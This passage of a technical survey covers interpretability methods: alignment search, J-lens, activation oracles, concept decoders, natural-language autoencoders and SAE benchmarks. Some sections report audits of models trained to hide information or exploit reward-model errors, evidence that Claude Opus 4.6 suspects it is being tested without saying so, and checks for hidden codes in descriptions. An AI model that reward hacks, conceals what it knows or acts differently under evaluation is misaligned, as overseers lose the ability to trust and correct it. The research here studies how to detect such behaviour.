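hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (mean of the k largest latents) × w

Training uses responses that express the concept and minimises

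−Σ log P(next token, given the changed activations) + λ Σ (latents outside the largest k)

If k = 2 and the latents are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, ReFT-r1 adds 3w to every activation and the penalty is 0.5λ. The first term of the loss falls only if adding w helps the model predict text about the concept. The size of the addition depends on how strongly w responds to the passage, so w has to detect something as well as steer. The penalty pushes the latents on the remaining tokens towards zero.

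This objective does not require the model to use w in its ordinary computation. In the three-unit network, h₂ is zero for every input, but raising it would raise the output. A direction that combines h₁ and h₂ could detect x through h₁ and steer the output through h₂, even though the network uses neither to compute its answer.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a network computes a particular intermediate quantity and stores it in a particular subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

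Suppose we hypothesise that a network adds three numbers a, b and c by first computing the inner sum a + b and then adding c. Take (1 + 2) + 3 as the base input and (4 + 1) + 6 as the source input. In the hypothesised algorithm, replacing the base's inner sum of 3 with the source's 5 changes the output from 6 to 5 + 3 = 8. An interchange intervention makes the matching swap in the network, replacing the part of the base activation thought to hold the inner sum with the same part of the source activation. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should also change from 6 to 8.

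The difficulty is finding the matching part. Suppose the network stores both quantities across two neurons and reads them back as follows:

h = S × (0.8, 0.6) + c × (−0.6, 0.8)

output = 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

The base activation is then (0.6, 4.2) and the source activation is (0.4, 7.8). Copying the first neuron from the source changes the output to 5.96, and copying the second changes it to 11.04. Neither gives 8, because each neuron mixes S and c.

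DAS rotates both activations before the swap and rotates the result back afterwards. The correct rotation here is R = [0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8]:

1. Rotating the base activation gives (3, 3), and rotating the source activation gives (5, 6).
2. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (5, 3).
3. Rotating back gives (2.2, 5.4).
4. The network continues from there and outputs 0.2 × 2.2 + 1.4 × 5.4 = 8.

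The researcher doesn't know R, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. It makes swaps between many pairs of inputs and adjusts R until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. The researcher also has to choose a layer and the number of coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number during training.

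Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The natural hypothesis is that the network computes the two comparisons separately. DAS reached 100% IIA for this hypothesis in the first layer. The best alignment that used whole neurons, without a learned rotation, reached 73%, and guessing gives about 50%. These accuracies are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used for training.

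A high IIA can still be misleading about what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT, an older language model, that judges whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation within this subspace separated it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, which showed that the model had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. When they ran the same check on the small network, they did not find the identities of the individual objects, which supports the claim that it stores the comparison itself.

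### How a concept's values are arranged

DAS can locate a variable such as the date, but it doesn't show how the model arranges the different dates. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) tests proposed arrangements. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The researcher gives each activation xᵢ a label yᵢ, defines the ideal distance d between any two labels, and finds a projection W that minimises

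Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. For dates, the labels run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. If the proposed shape is a line, the ideal distance is the difference δ between the labels. If it is a circle, the distance is 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)). Labels of 0.05 and 0.95, in January and December, are 0.9 apart on the line, close to the maximum of 1. On the circle they are 0.62 apart, where the maximum is 2.

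To compare shapes, SMDS measures how well the distances match on activations that it did not use to fit W:

stress = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues gave several language models short texts about three people and a question, such as who took a bus first. A circle generally fitted the dates best, but the same kind of text produced clusters when the question was who was born in a particular season. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

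Randomly shuffled labels gave much higher stress, so the method doesn't fit a shape well to arbitrary labels. The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.2 3B uses the subspace by adding noise to it. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in the subspace. But noise destroys both the information and its arrangement, so the test doesn't show that the circular shape itself matters. Several shapes also often had similar stress, and SMDS can only compare shapes that someone has proposed.

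### Concepts that nobody labelled

The most obvious objection to supervised methods is that they cannot find a concept nobody thought to label. An auditor will not write examples of a hidden behaviour they have not imagined. Wu and colleagues reply that adding a concept takes few resources and doesn't require retraining the rest of the dictionary, and they released directions for about 16,000 concepts. But they took the list of concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, so an unsupervised method had already found those concepts. They see the two approaches as complementary, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the objection, since even a very long list covers only what someone or some other method has already found.

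### Interpretability illusions

Another objection is that a search for a direction that changes the output may succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with the three-unit network. They call h₁ disconnected, because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the two:

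base (1, 0, 1), source (5, 0, 5), after the swap (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x. But h₃, the only unit that normally carries x, has not changed. The swap used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then gave milk to somebody, and it should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that the order of the names matters to this computation, but that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, where more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

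| Part swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation did not. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as one would expect of an illusion. An MLP has many disconnected directions, because its output matrix in GPT-2 small maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. The residual-stream direction passed the same test, so the problem doesn't affect every result from DAS.

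*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the researchers who developed DAS, disputes this interpretation and argues that the test can also reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The effect is this small only because the vector is shorter than length 1. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the output to 5, but so does the remainder of the illusory direction when it is rescaled. The small network therefore doesn't show whether the test works.

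The reply's practical objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, so anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that a part of the model can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, since three parts with this much effect would change it together. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The reply points out that such a direction can overfit, and that the experiment tests only the trivial hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer. It recommends training on many pairs, testing on new ones, and choosing a hypothesis that could be false.

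### Alignments in networks that cannot do the task

A high IIA is not sufficient either. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the matching task. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. Even though DAS learns only a rotation, it can find a direction that happens to produce the required outputs if it has enough random structure to search.

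The problem is much worse if DAS may use any reversible function in place of a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can then be aligned with any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that activations at every layer still distinguish all the inputs, and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. Consider a network that adds three numbers in a single step, with no inner sum. If its activation still identifies the input as 1, 2 and 3, a complicated enough function can compute 1 + 2 itself. When a swap changes that sum to 5, the function can return an activation that makes the network output 8. IIA is then perfect even though the function, rather than the network, computed the inner sum.

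Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John, using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A flexible non-linear function reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model started to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This favours linear maps, but their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

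Researchers had a similar argument about whether a complex probe finds information in the network or learns the task itself, and they never agreed on a limit on complexity. Instead, they measured how much a probe could memorise, or reported its accuracy together with its complexity. For DAS, the most useful control may be a test on values not used in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear function's IIA on the new names was low. Another check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, where any IIA above chance comes from the search rather than from anything the network has learned.

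Although DAS is restricted to linear maps, it can isolate variables that span more than one direction. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate the plane and swap the day as a whole. But a linear map could miss a variable that the network doesn't store in a linear subspace, so a low IIA doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

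## Translating activations into natural language

Distributed alignment search requires a hypothesis in advance, and SAE latents have to be labeled after training. Turning activations directly into text could avoid both requirements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) argues that text is also more expressive than a fixed set of latents. For example, it would take several latents to convey that a user is writing in English but probably grew up speaking Russian, and a list of those latents wouldn't show how they fit together. The main risk is that a language model can write a fluent but false description of an activation.

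### Words that an activation promotes

The simplest translation is a ranked list of single words, such as the J-lens produces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons.

A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method called the logit lens applies W_U directly to activations from earlier layers. But different layers can store the same content in different directions, so the J-lens first corrects for the change:

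J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative is a matrix showing how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final residual stream at position t′. The average covers t′ = t and all later positions, over a thousand prompts. A word therefore scores highly if the activation tends to make the model produce that word, now or later, across many contexts.

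Suppose there are only two words, and W_U takes the score for "spider" from the first entry of the final vector and the score for "ant" from the second. Suppose also that J_ℓ swaps the two entries. Ignoring normalisation, the activation (0.2, 2) scores 2 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", while the logit lens would rank "ant" first. Each word's vector at layer ℓ is its row of W_U J_ℓ, so the vector for "spider" is (0, 1).

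Researchers can also use these vectors to swap the amounts of two words in an activation. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers, though it's in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unstated concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "spider" vector doesn't work only because it contains some of the "8" vector.

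In the study, an activation's J-space component is the part that a few word vectors (usually no more than 25) can rebuild. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but it had a large effect on reasoning. The researchers made probes for the unspoken concepts without using the J-lens, then split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

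Much of what a model does doesn't appear in this component or doesn't depend on it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The J-lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can identify only concepts with single-token names, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other.

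Most SAE latents lie largely outside the J-space and tend to represent syntax and other low-level information, so an SAE covers much that the J-lens misses. But the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer and no training or labelling. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by deriving a direction for a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation. Because the candidate phrases come partly from the source text, the paper also tests whether the ranking changes when the candidates stay the same but the activation is replaced with another.

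### Answering questions about activations

With LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, a researcher can ask specific questions that a list of words can't answer, such as whether a model represents the user as a woman. The researcher inserts an activation into a second language model and asks about it in plain English. The second model's training examples combine an activation, a question and a known answer. If a system prompt tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, for instance, the question might be about the chatbot's tone.

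Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and at an early layer the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling gives very large and very small activations equal influence.

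The training data included questions about system prompts and yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks. The oracle also had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that the activations came from. This prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training on about a million examples took only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B.

An oracle receives the whole activation, so there is no bottleneck between the activation and the answer. Training rewards only correct answers, so the oracle doesn't have to give a complete account or show what its answers are based on.

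Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that others had trained to withhold information. Some of these models gave hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When the withheld information was an instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better than an SAE-based method at revealing what a model had learned about the user's gender. These are good results given that the oracle had not been trained on activations from these models, but on one of the three tasks a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

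The answers can depend heavily on details of the set-up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in both the LatentQA conversations and the token-prediction task, and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and a stronger injection. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and checkpoint. It instead tried inserting activations into a copy of Qwen3 4B that had not been trained to read them. When asked for a document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty.

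### A short list of concepts

Predictive concept decoders put a sparse code between the activation and the answer, so that a person can inspect what the answer was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each token, an encoder turns the activation a into

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

where TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. The decoder, a copy of Llama with additional trained weights, receives only a′ and a question.

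Unlike an SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations, the encoder learns to help a decoder predict upcoming text. Huang and colleagues cut web text into 48-token passages, gave the encoder Llama's activations on the middle 16 tokens, and trained the decoder to predict the last 16 using the encoder's output. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to one answer.

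On two user attributes held out from this training, the decoder eventually matched a LatentQA model that read the whole activation. A version with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly, so an encoding trained for reconstruction wasn't a good substitute here. However, the SAE's latents were at least as easy for people to interpret. With enough training data, SAEs with 50 active latents scored higher on interpretability than the concept decoder, and when the researchers injected a known concept into Llama, the SAE's latents matched it directly more often.

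The bottleneck helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Huang and colleagues used disguised requests to get Llama to produce dangerous instructions, then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each succeeded less than 30% of the time. With another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, which suggests that the 16 concepts left out something important.

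The concept list offers a partial check on the decoder's surprising answers. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers described Llama as considering times or dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of these cases, and earlier work had found that suppressing date neurons corrects the error. When Llama refused harmful requests, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability, and a concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of 50 cases. This is weaker evidence because the concept's description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so it could be active for other reasons.

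### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall form as an SAE, but its code is a text of up to about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs from two language models:

1. The describer, a copy of the model under study, receives the activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
2. The rebuilder, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ.
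3. Training adjusts both models to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

The rebuilder can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the describer has to learn by reinforcement learning because it chooses whole words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to smaller errors become more likely. If h = (0.6, 0.8), training favours a description that the rebuilder turns into (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.08, over one that it turns into (1, 0), with an error of 0.8.

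Reinforcement learning needs no labeled data, but the NLA needs a starting point. Without one, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 short texts and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They first trained the describer and the rebuilder on these descriptions. The NLAs then explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

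The bottleneck forces the description to contain whatever the rebuilder needs to recover the activation, but the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. The describer could encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French before passing them to the rebuilder. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording.

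The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the content has an effect. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This steered the model to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description worked in the older Haiku 3.5 but had no effect in Opus 4.6. The description therefore captures something the model uses, but the rebuilt activation is not always an adequate substitute for the original.

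In one audit, AI agents had to find the common cause of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, in a version of Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it to exploit the errors of a reward model, which scores responses during training. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help because they had latents for individual habits but not for exploiting a reward model's errors. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, however, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

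NLAs also seem to work on vectors unlike those they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) combined activations into analogies. For "king" minus "man" plus "woman", for instance, a good description should mention a queen and leave out the man. Across four models, the descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. The NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only in the largest model.

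Lin and Chanin (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that a describer can also coherently describe an SAE's decoder directions. This is surprising because a describer trains on whole activations, which combine many features, while a decoder direction is meant to represent just one. It is unclear why this works. If it proves reliable, researchers could label a latent from its direction alone, without collecting text that activates it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model specifically for this task and uses an additional map to describe latents from other models.

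### Invented descriptions

The main objection to these methods is that the content of a description may come from the describing model rather than from the activation. The model has learned a lot about the world and how texts usually continue, so it can produce a plausible description from a few clues. The J-lens is less prone to this problem because it applies the same fixed matrix to every activation, although a person can still read too much into the words it lists.

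A correct description may still reveal little about a model's thinking. An activation contains much of the preceding text, so a describer could recover that text and answer from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on most of their tests. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a small model trained to turn activations back into text did better than describers built from the larger models that had produced the activations. Building a describer from the model it describes may therefore matter less than expected.

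One control is to ask about facts that appear nowhere in the text. Li and colleagues designed such a test in 2025, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version by fine-tuning models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. The test may be unusually hard, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that oracles don't learn to express uncertainty, which makes their wrong answers hard to spot.

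*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different control. One of its tests is whether descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. To check that the model's knowledge of this is hidden, the researchers asked the original model directly for the writer's native language, using 32 different wordings.

NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this rate stayed roughly constant during training. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that does not appear in the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting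 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found a more serious problem by changing the summaries used to start training. NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B were somewhat resistant to irrelevant statements in the summaries. But an NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

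This is possible because the rebuilder only needs different descriptions for different activations. Suppose the describer writes about a wedding whenever the text concerns tax, and about soup whenever it concerns shipping. The rebuilder can learn this code and recover the activations accurately. Paraphrasing and translation would not expose the problem, because they preserve the meaning of false statements too. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true, and the plausibility of ordinary NLAs must come largely from Claude's summaries. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) indicates, a description can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining it.

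Claims about a model's thoughts are harder to check than claims about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They examined descriptions of its activations at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description expressed this suspicion. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered the rate, as expected.

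These experiments are good evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations, since a describer that only invented suspicions would not respond to steering this way. They do not show that any single description is correct. In one evaluation, the model wrote that it was being tested, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

Haiku 3.5's developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, and some descriptions in the audit named that study. But the describer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study too, and the mention could have come from either the activation or the describer's own weights. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation matters but doesn't rule out recall from the weights. A stronger test would be to describe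 the audited model's activations with a describer that had never been trained on the documents.

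## Finding unknown concepts and acting on known ones

In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the agents saw a model's odd habits and had to work out what caused them. They could not have had labelled examples of the cause, because finding it was the task. In most comparisons of feature-finding methods, a researcher instead names a concept, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge, and each method has to detect it in text or make a model write about it. SAEs have done badly in many of these comparisons, but their defenders reply that the comparisons test the wrong use.

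### The case for discovery

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the researcher supplies a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method returns concepts. The researcher may already be familiar with a returned concept, such as surprise, without knowing that it makes people click.

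Their main example is a project led by Movva that generates hypotheses from text. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how much attention a headline received.
3. Ask a language model to describe each selected latent from the texts that activate it. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers.

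This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences, prompting a language model, or selecting entries of the embeddings without an SAE. People also rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Other researchers used the same approach to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo 2, and found that the larger one is better at handling archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Applying the approach to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

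A latent can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would ruin it as a detector. Suppose a latent for questions is active on only 60 of the 100 headlines that contain one. Missing 40% of them makes it a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea that questions attract more readers. The researcher can then test this by labeling every headline directly, without using the latent. Absorption, which makes latents miss cases unpredictably, therefore matters much less for discovery.

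The argument is persuasive that an unsupervised dictionary is useful, but less persuasive that it should be an SAE. Some of the best examples, such as how a model plans a rhyme or adds 36 and 59, come from transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs for convenience. The headline project also studied the texts rather than the network. A concept can predict clicks even if the embedding model doesn't use it, so success there is weak evidence that SAEs reveal how a model works.

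### Detecting and steering with named concepts

AxBench, the best-known test of SAEs on known concepts, covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Wu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

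score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the combined score zero. An answer that ignores the instruction therefore scores zero, however well it expresses the concept. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength of each intervention and the other half to test it.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
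|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on examples of the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

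The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' failure at detection came from poor descriptions rather than missing features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions often name single tokens and miss broader ideas. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, at 0.914. Much of the detection test can therefore be done without looking inside a model, and the small differences among the best methods are weak evidence about the model's features.

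The steering results are harder to explain away, since labelled examples did not help the SAEs there. However, Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, which complicates the comparison. Each concept is guaranteed to have a latent that is supposed to represent it, but if the description is wrong, the SAE has to steer with a latent for something else, while the supervised methods learn the concept as described.

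### Probing with scarce or unreliable labels

Supervised methods have an advantage when good labels are plentiful. SAEs might do better when labels are few or wrong, because a classifier that chooses among ready-made concepts has less to learn. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

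For their SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. The alternatives were five kinds of classifier trained on the model's activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

With so many methods, one will look best on any dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They compared a researcher who could choose SAE probes with one who could not. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on new data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. Having the SAE probe as an option then lowers the researcher's score on new data by 0.02.

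The results were negative in every condition:

- **Plenty of balanced data.** The researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.
- **Scarce data.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, having SAE probes available gave no meaningful improvement.
- **Unequal classes.** The same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
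- **Wrong labels.** With up to half the labels flipped, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. This was a direct comparison, because corrupted validation data can't be trusted to choose a method.
- **Shifted data.** On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One latent shows how a clear feature can fail on shifted data. The latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The description did not include this limit.

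Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the baseline in that work was too weak. When SAE probes used every token in a text and the baseline used only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%. When the baseline also used every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs and took little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". The two studies used different tasks, but they share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

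Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to discovery when they used latents to find flaws in two datasets. A latent for ungrammatical text flagged many sentences labeled grammatical in CoLA, a standard dataset for judging grammaticality, and those sentences often were ungrammatical. The majority verdict of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style.

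The researchers then showed that logistic regression could reveal both faults. For example, they exposed the punctuation problem by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They take this as a reason to doubt that SAEs were needed. But they had first found both faults with an SAE, and it is much easier to find a known fault than to notice a new one. They acknowledge that a single classifier mixes all its cues in one direction, while SAE latents can separate them.

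### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a named concept |
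| Absorption | Whether more specific latents take over part of a general concept |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge about dangerous biology but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
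| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's latents damages only that class's classifier |

The last six measures start from a concept that a researcher has named, so *SAEBench* mostly measures how well SAEs handle known concepts. Its main purpose is to compare SAEs with each other. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and specific concepts together in a hierarchy. At the usual sparsity levels, they were best on five of the eight measures but reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other types. For most of the other types, a larger dictionary improved reconstruction and interpretability but made absorption worse. A researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error could therefore easily pick one that does worse on other measures.

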